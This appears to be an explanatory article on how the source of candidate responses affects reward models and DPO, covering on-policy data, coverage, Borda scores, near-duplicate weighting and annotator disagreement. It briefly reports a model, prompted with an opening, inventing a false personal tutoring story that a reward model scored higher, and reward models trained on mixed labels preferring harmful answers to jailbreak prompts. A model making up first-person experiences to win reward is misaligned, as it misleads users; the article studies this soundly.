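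For this, they used PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after imitation training. They also tried a simpler use, in which the Tulu model before PPO writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on the test, including some that the team had deliberately trained on reversed labels. The last two columns are averages over different sets of benchmarks.

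| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Picking one of 16 responses | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (9 reward models) | Tulu data, sometimes with Skywork data added | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu (2) | Skywork data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (3) | Tulu data, sometimes with Skywork data added | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

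The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores but improved the policy least, although Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. Changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point did not close the gap. Among the Tulu-based reward models trained on Tulu data, a 19-point difference in test scores had almost no effect on the policy.

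The Llama-based reward models could judge Tulu's writing, since they were the best at picking from 16 responses that Tulu had written. They may have judged the policy well at the start and then overrated some of the new responses it produced during PPO, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't test which models should write the candidates, because the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models learned from much the same responses. The Skywork-only models come closer to such a test, but their prompts changed along with their responses.

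Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model family they were built from, so the choice of starting model can affect training in this way too. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

### What DPO does with text the policy would hardly write

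DPO directly changes the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses in the data, without a separate reward model that could learn the wrong scores. If those responses come from sources other than the policy, it may give them almost no probability before training.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *3D-Properties* for Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English models. The 33-billion-parameter version gave tokens in its own mathematics solutions an average probability of about 70%, compared with about 24% for tokens in solutions from a textbook-style dataset. At 200 tokens, a dataset solution would therefore be about $10^{93}$ times less probable than one of the model's own.

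DPO with the dataset solutions as preferred responses raised the average probability per token of those solutions from 24% to 28%. This makes a 200-token solution roughly 50 trillion times as likely, but the model still has no realistic chance of writing it. Training on that solution can help only if the model generalises from it, perhaps by setting out its steps more clearly on other problems.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, goes further and argues that DPO can't teach a response that the reference model would never generate. This is true of a response with a probability of exactly zero, but language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. By the same argument, the paper predicts that such responses produce no training signal because their scores grow without limit. At the start of DPO, however, the policy and the reference model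 are usually identical, so every response has the same score and produces an ordinary training signal.

A different difficulty concerns the rejected response. Take the two answers about sleep, with B preferred to A. Yan and colleagues calculated how strongly the DPO penalty reacts to a small change in each probability:

$$\frac{\text{reaction to } \pi(A)}{\text{reaction to } \pi(B)} = -\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}$$

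When B is 100 times as probable as A, the penalty is 100 times as sensitive to a change in A's probability as to the same change in B's. Training then mostly lowers A's probability and does little to raise B's. Because A and B share many words and phrases, B's probability may fall too, which is the problem Lambert warns about. A rejected response from another model tends to start with a low probability, so training reaches this imbalance sooner.

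The formula exaggerates the imbalance, though, because training software works with logarithms of probabilities, and on that scale the two pushes are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the pushes on individual tokens are similar in size but argue that the effect still matters over a whole response.

### Four combinations of sources

Yan and colleagues tested whether the source of each response matters by training two Baichuan2 models on mathematics pairs with different origins. For pairs written entirely by Baichuan2, the 33-billion-parameter model gave eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst. Preferred responses from outside Baichuan2 were the dataset's own solutions, and rejected responses from outside came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 also graded the final tests. The table shows the share of answers that got full marks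 on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, and on the easier SuperCLUE-Math.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 33B | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen 7B | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
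| Dataset | Qwen 7B | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

Pairs written entirely by Baichuan2 gave the best or joint best result in every column. The advantage is clear for the smaller model, but for the larger one, the results for the four kinds of pairs are within 1.7 points of each other on MATH, which could be chance with 2,000 test problems.

The larger model's results on SuperCLUE fit a different explanation, that DPO could lower the penalty by making the model write more or less like itself, whatever the quality of the mathematics. Its score fell only when either the preferred or the rejected response always came from Baichuan2 and the other never did. It did as well with pairs containing none of its own responses as with pairs it wrote entirely itself. He and colleagues found a similar drop with Tulu when the policy's own response always won or always lost. The smaller model's results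 don't fit this explanation, because it did worst with pairs containing none of its own responses.

Response quality also varied between the four datasets, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of closeness. It does count against the common practice of pairing a correct textbook solution with the model's own wrong answer and assuming that the result must be good training data.

### Coverage

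Reward models and DPO depend on data that include the kinds of response the policy will write after training. Theorists call this coverage. Suppose the ideal policy would answer half of all requests for comfort with a question, but only 1% of the candidates do. Such replies would be 50 times as common in the ideal policy's output as in the data, so annotators would label few examples of the replies for which labels would be most useful.

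Kim and colleagues define coverage using the features of responses. Their number $C$ is the smallest factor by which one must multiply the variation in the data to at least match the variation among the ideal policy's responses in every direction. A high $C$ means poor coverage. $C$ cannot exceed the largest ratio of probabilities, which is 50 in the example, and it can be much lower if the data contain responses similar to the ideal policy's.

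They prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method that learns only from a fixed set of labels shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is larger when coverage is worse. If $C$ is 50 times larger, the developer needs 50 times as many labels for the same accuracy.

Collecting labels in batches changes this calculation. Each round of on-policy DPO moves the policy towards the ideal one, so its next candidates include more of the responses that matter, and the labels on them are more informative. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from a starting distance of $R$, the two approaches need roughly this many labels:

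$$\text{fixed data: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh batches: the larger of } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ and } C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

With $C$ at 1,000, $R$ at 4 and a target error of 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for fixed data and about 3,700 for fresh batches. The formulas leave out constants that can be large, so these numbers illustrate the pattern but don't predict how many labels a real project would need. The proof assumes that simple weighted features describe the policy and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO also beat the off-policy version in their experiments with language models.

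The first batch still has to be large enough to cover the ideal policy at least thinly. If the starting policy never generates a reply that asks a grieving user a question, sampling from it again won't produce a label on such a reply. Outside candidates can help. Kim and colleagues point out that when another model wrote the data, coverage depends on that model and may be better or worse than the policy's own. They also propose taking half the candidates from the current policy and half from a fixed collection chosen in advance to vary in every relevant feature. In their theory, two rounds are enough, however poor the policy's initial coverage.

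Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good result from DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and unlimited labels in which DPO can move the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all, depending on how often annotators compare each pair. A policy that can't match all the preferences fits the most frequent comparisons best, so a developer who adds an outside model to the pool also has to decide how often to include that model's responses in comparisons.

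### Trading closeness for quality

The policy's own candidates can't be much better than the policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, looked for a way to use a stronger model's quality without moving too far from the policy's own writing. They measured quality with a reward model called ArmoRM and closeness with a formula from earlier work:

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v \pi(v)^2}\right)$$

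For each of the response's $n$ tokens, the numerator is the probability the policy gives the token $y_t$. The denominator is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, which equals the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the policy gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%, the denominator is 0.68, so the ratio is 1.18 for the likelier word and 0.29 for the other. Text typical of the policy has a value near 1.

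In their method, the stronger model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, writes the first few tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. They also tried having the policy rewrite Qwen's whole response. For every kind of data, ArmoRM scored five responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a DPO pair. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on both benchmarks.

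| Who wrote the candidates | ArmoRM score | Closeness | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's responses | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemma, continuing from Qwen's first four tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Even the outside pairs improved Gemma greatly, and its own pairs were only two or three points better. Borrowing just the first four tokens of a response produced most of the gain in ArmoRM's score and kept the text almost as close to Gemma's own output. Longer openings improved quality little more and made the text less typical of Gemma. AlpacaEval results were best with openings of two to ten tokens. With Llama 3 as the policy, the order was the same, with scores of 46.9 for Qwen's pairs, 48.1 for Llama 3's own and 50.6 for the combination.

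The choice of outside model mattered more. After training on pairs from Athene, a 70-billion-parameter model, Gemma scored 57.2 on AlpacaEval 2, about 11 points lower than after training on its own pairs. Reusing someone else's preference data may therefore reduce performance slightly or substantially, depending on which model produced the responses.

Some of the combined method's lead may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but used recommended settings for the policy's own pairs. The extra quality was also measured by ArmoRM, whose scores may differ from human judgments. One prompt asked for an event in which "you" had made a positive impact on someone's life. On its own, Gemma answered that, as a language model, it had no such experiences. Given the opening "A few years ago", it invented a story about tutoring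 a girl in fractions. ArmoRM's score rose from 0.08 to 0.23, though many people would call the second answer worse because it is false.

#### The rule that the outside response must win

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always took the preferred response from the stronger model and the rejected one from the policy. They dropped any pair in which the policy's response scored higher. They report worse results than with pairs made up only of the policy's responses, but give no figures.

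They suggest that the rule distorts the preferences because the policy's response is sometimes better. But they had already removed the pairs where it was, so the remaining labels still agreed with ArmoRM. A more likely problem is that this removal left no example in which a response in the policy's own style was preferred. A response's source therefore predicted every label, as in the Baichuan2 pairs that combined dataset solutions with the model's own answers.

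### When pairs from other models work well

In one case from the same research, however, pairs written by Qwen improved the AlpacaEval score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more than the model's own pairs did. The model had gone through imitation training but little else. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the large difference in quality, and suggest that a model with so little earlier training suffers less from unfamiliar text.

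Geng and colleagues also got good results with cheap pairs from two Qwen models, and the Tulu model they trained on these pairs had likewise received only imitation training beforehand. The Gemma and Llama models that did better with their own pairs were finished chat models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proposes a general version of this pattern, in which a model benefits first from diverse candidates that introduce new preferences and later from high-quality candidates that refine them. Experiments on five models, including Llama, Qwen and Pythia, support this division into stages.

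One exception is a smaller Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. It was also a finished chat model, but it scored about the same with Qwen's pairs (50.7) as with its own (50.4). Its own responses were probably weak enough that the higher quality of Qwen's responses made up for their being less similar to the model's output.

By contrast, *CroCo* (2026) found little benefit from training on another model's responses. It trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs written by the 3-billion-parameter Aya. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas EuroLLM's own pairs brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings. Aya's pairs had worked well for training Aya itself, so the paper concludes that the data's source matters, not its quality. That doesn't quite follow, because responses good enough to improve a small model may be too weak for one three times its size. Aya's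 pairs worked better for EuroLLM with DPO than with imitation training.

These results favour outside pairs when the policy has had little preference training, when the outside responses are clearly better than its own, and when a response's source doesn't reveal its label. The last condition seems to matter most when the policy is one of the sources, which it was not in Geng and colleagues' main experiments. All this evidence comes from AI judges, reward models or assumptions about which model is better. Kutalev and Markoff have human comparisons, but these concern reward models, for which the case against relying only on outside responses is stronger.

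### Variants of the policy as a compromise

Variants of one model, such as those Meta used for Llama 2 and Llama 3, share most of their training and tend to choose similar words. A reward model trained on their responses therefore scores policy responses that resemble its training data. The variants can still differ in skill, so a programming specialist like Meta's can provide better answers than the policy's in a similar style.

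Results for the smaller Baichuan2 model give some evidence that responses from another model in the same family are close enough. The smaller model couldn't produce enough good solutions itself, so its best training pairs came from the 33-billion-parameter version. It gave those responses an average probability of about 40% per token, compared with 19% for the dataset's solutions and 18% for Qwen's. Although the pairs were technically off-policy, training on them raised its SuperCLUE score from 46.3% to 52.8%. The larger model was also better at math, so closeness can't explain all of the improvement.

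Variants of the policy also help with coverage, because a newer or more specialised version may already write some of the responses that the policy will produce after the next round of training. Annotators can then label those responses in advance. If the variants each win some comparisons and lose others, knowing which model wrote a response reveals less about its label than it does when every comparison pairs a strong model with a weak one.

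The shared training that keeps variants close also limits their variety. If every version answers a grieving user with the same secular reassurance, choosing among them won't reveal who would have preferred a religious reply. Asking one model for several different responses, as Zhang and colleagues did, can produce that reply in wording close to the policy's own. But a response that is natural after an instruction to be diverse may be very improbable after the user's message alone, which is the probability DPO uses. A developer can check this before paying for labels by calculating the closeness measure without the instruction.

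## How does the mix of candidates change the preferences that are learned?

The mix of candidates matters even when every label is accurate, because people disagree. A reward model gives each response one score, so it has to merge conflicting rankings into a single order. That order can depend on which other responses are in the pool.

Suppose another model adds a three-page guide (C) to the two earlier answers about sleep, the single sentence (A) and the long, structured list (B). Of the annotators, 60% like short answers and rank A over B over C. The other 40% want detail but find three pages too long, so they rank B over C over A.

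With only A and B in the pool, A wins 60% of comparisons. When C is added, A also beats C 60% of the time, so its average win rate stays at 60%. B still wins only 40% of the time against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average win rate rises from 40% to 70%. B now has the higher average, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the decoy effect described earlier, by contrast, a third response changes an individual's choice.

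This average win rate is called the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the 18th century. In a pool of $m$ candidates, it is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Some researchers also count a comparison of $y$ with itself as half a win, which changes the scores but not their order.

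### When a reward model follows the Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda scores if labels are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

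Training raises a response's score when the response wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it when the response wins less often. The scores stop changing when each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. A response with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

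For the pool of A, B and C, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78%. These average 60%, as they should, but the true figure is 60% for each pair. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most prefer A.

Real training doesn't fully meet any of the three conditions. If annotators compare A with C and B with C but never A with B, B comes out far ahead because it always beats C. Real reward models also can't set each response's score independently, because they compute all scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. For example, a model that could measure only length, trained on a pool where longer answers usually won, would score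 a padded answer above a concise one that everybody preferred.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the reward model's rule so that it ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C, so it comes first whether or not C is in the pool. But this method treats a 60% majority like a unanimous one, so the reward model never learns that 40% of people rank A last.

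### Whether B's lead is a mistake

Arguably, C should be irrelevant, because a developer choosing between A and B wants to know which one people prefer, and 60% prefer A.

There is also a case for B. Nobody ranks it last, and the people who prefer it put A two places lower, whereas those who prefer A put B only one place lower. The Borda score in effect treats a larger difference in rank as a stronger preference, so it favours responses most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics object that this rewards bland responses.

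The number of places between two responses depends on the pool, which is a problem for this argument. If the third candidate were instead a three-sentence answer that both groups ranked between A and B, A would keep its lead of 0.6 to 0.4. C does show that the 40% would rather read three pages than one sentence, but the developer may have included it only because a particular model was available.

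More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) with two hypothetical populations choosing between the same two responses. In the first, everyone mildly prefers one response and chooses it two times out of three. In the second, half the people choose that response almost every time, and the other half choose it only one time in three. It gets two-thirds of the votes in both populations, but in the second its advantage in average satisfaction can be arbitrarily large. No method can distinguish the two populations using only anonymous votes on this pair, even with unlimited votes.

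Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda order matches the order of average satisfaction when differences between people affect every response in the same random way, like measurement error. In their counterexample, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices learns to favour these answers, although information about the grant matters greatly to the students who need it.

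### Near-duplicates in the pool

Suppose other models also write one-sentence answers about sleep, so similar to A that annotators choose among them at random. Each of these near-duplicates has the same win rates against B and C as A does.

| Pool | Borda score of A | Borda score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A, B, C and one more copy of A | 0.57 | 0.60 |
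| A, B, C and two more copies of A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A, B, C and three more copies of A | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The copies lower both scores, but they lower B's faster. Against an opponent like A, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's (50% compared with 40%). The same is true against an opponent like B (60% compared with 50%). Against C, A's win rate is 40 points lower (60% compared with 100%). If a share $c$ of the pool consists of responses like C, A's lead is

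$$0.1(1-c) - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c$$

where each response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. A therefore leads when less than 20% of the pool resembles C, and B leads when more than 20% does.

Extra copies of B help A in the same way. Two extra copies produce a tie, and three put A ahead. In this example, the copies make C rarer, and C is the opponent that B beats most easily. Near-duplicates therefore don't act like additional votes for the response they copy.

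Models from different companies often write similar responses, so a pool of candidates can unintentionally fill up with near-duplicates. Suppose a developer uses six models, four of which answer in one sentence, one with a list and one with a long guide. Guides make up 17% of the pool, and the reward model learns to prefer the single sentence. If the developer replaces two of the one-sentence models with models that write guides, the share of guides rises to 50% and the reward model learns to prefer the list. The developer might conclude that annotators had begun to want more detail, even though only the mix of models had changed.

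The learned preferences depend on how often each kind of response appears in comparisons, not on how many models there are. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score against the distribution from which the developer draws candidates. For on-policy data, this distribution is the policy's own output, so each response is scored against the kinds of responses the policy tends to produce. They also note that the number of paraphrases of each answer in a pool depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

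### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues wanted a training method that is what they call robust to approximate clones. When a response similar enough to an existing one joins the pool, such a method gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the scores of all the earlier candidates.

The standard method provably fails this test. One example has three groups of annotators and three responses, a, b and c, with average win rates of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. Adding an exact copy of c changes the averages for a and b to 0.51 and 0.53, so b overtakes a. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but that doesn't handle responses that are only nearly the same.

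Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is. The software represents every response as a point in a space, for example by its embedding. A response's weight, $w$, is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If three candidates sit at three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth candidate placed very close to the last one takes most of its weight, but the two together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the last one had alone.

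Training then multiplies the usual penalty for each pair by both responses' weights:

$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\, w(y')\, P(y \succ y') \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y - r_{y'})}}$$

A small penalty also keeps the scores from becoming too large. The scores rank responses in the same order as a weighted average win rate, in which beating one of many similar responses counts for less than beating an unusual one.

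The proof that this method is robust assumes that every pair has enough labels for the win rates in the data to match those in the population. It also assumes that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model and values similar responses similarly. The last assumption can fail. For example, the sleep answer that copied A but recommended strong coffee at bedtime would be close to A in many embeddings, but its advice is much worse.

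Stable scores can still be wrong. In the sleep example, weighting stops extra copies of A from changing the winner, but B wins only if C's weight is above 20%. C's weight depends on how the embedding arranges the three responses and where the developer draws the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer now has to decide which responses count as close, instead of having to find duplicates.

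The method also gives an unusual response a large weight whether it expresses a neglected view or is nonsense. And it can give little weight to the responses that the policy writes most often, where the reward model's accuracy matters most.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single request, to describe Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three types of annotator with different interests. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the second included added descriptions of restaurants, which were similar to those about food. The topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, because most of the simulated annotators preferred art to food and most preferred food to romance. The weighted model's scores hardly changed.

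No people made these choices, and the researchers produced the clusters by asking for particular topics. They note that ordinary answers about Paris might be more balanced and that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

### Comparing pairs without giving scores

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues propose training without individual scores. Their preference model takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Unlike any set of Bradley-Terry scores, it can therefore represent all three facts about the sleep answers: A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

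They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The solution is called a Nash equilibrium. In training, the current policy generates one response and a second policy generates the other. In one version of the method, the second policy is a blend of the current policy and the initial policy. The preference model's prediction is the reward.

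For the sleep question, the solution is always a one-sentence answer, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. Adding C or exact copies of any response does not change this. The method therefore avoids the instability, but it gives 40% of people the answer they like least. Someone who thinks B is the better compromise would not consider this an improvement.

When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy is a mixture of responses. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The policy produces a and c about 42% of the time each and b about 15%. If c gains an exact copy, c and the copy share the 42%.

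The choice of candidates affects what a preference model learns, because it determines which pairs the model is trained on and how well it predicts people's judgments of the others. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model depends on the distribution of its training data, whereas a preference model "essentially" does not. This is true if every relevant pair has enough labels, but in practice most pairs have none.

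The solution can also be sensitive to small errors. With only ten labels comparing A and B, B has a 17% chance of winning more of them, even though 60% of people prefer A. If the preference model learned that result, B would appear to beat everything and the solution would switch entirely from A to B.

Near-duplicates can cause similar jumps, and Halpern and colleagues note that this can happen however close the copy is to the original. If 50.1% of people preferred a slightly reworded A to the original, the equilibrium would use only the reworded version. The change in wording would hardly matter to users, but confirming such a small advantage would take hundreds of thousands of labels, so in most datasets the winner would depend on chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model makes these jumps less abrupt.

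### Whether disagreement reflects different preferences

These effects matter most if annotators really want different things. If disagreement came only from careless mistakes, collecting more labels would gradually reveal a shared ranking.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including the strongly divided pairs that NVIDIA's filtering had removed. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred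 the other.

To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and marked the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
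| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes, but the table only partly supports this. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and a visible difference in length may not be why the annotators disagreed. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

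Carelessness could also produce much of the disagreement. If four people had identical tastes but each chose the worse response 10% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others on 34% of pairs, not far below the 39% in MultiPref. Carelessness less easily explains cases where people strongly prefer opposite responses. Repeating the comparisons with the same people would help separate carelessness from differences in taste.

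Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The models give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses and attributed the rest to hidden context. In one version, the share from differences between responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which standard applied.

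Combining the standards also affected what ordinary reward models preferred. The researchers tested them on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, while the model trained on both kinds of labels did so in 25.1%. Judging each response by the low end of its range of scores reduced the rate to 13.4% in one version, but slightly lowered accuracy on helpfulness.

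Reward models can also hide disagreement by giving two responses clearly different scores when annotators were divided over which was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict each response's combined helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly divided ones. A policy trained with this reward model would therefore be pushed towards one response in a divided pair almost as strongly as towards a response that everyone preferred.

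### Pool effects in real votes

Researchers have measured the effect of the candidate pool in human data, though the effect they measured was on rankings of models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 votes from Arena, covering 55 models. The researchers removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, recalculated the ranking and compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full ranking. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters correctly, removing competitors would change this order only by chance.

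Including a family of models could move another model one to four places in the ranking. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest Claude model had taken part in about 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model. Removing votes also makes a ranking less precise, so the researchers repeated the test after deleting the same number of votes at random. The lost precision explained only some of the movement. For example, the boosts from including the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than any produced by random deletion.

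Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the family with the largest effect on each model, which favours extreme results. When they removed single models, they ran only five random deletions for each comparison. Models with nearly equal ratings can also swap ranks after a tiny change.

A similar effect in a reward model could be larger or smaller, because a reward model scores individual responses and learns from features that many models share. PRISM's opening turns would allow a first test with human labels. A researcher could train one reward model on responses from all 21 models and another with one company's responses removed, then check whether the two rank the remaining responses in the same order. Deleting the same number of labels at random, as in the Arena study, would show how much of any difference came from having less data.
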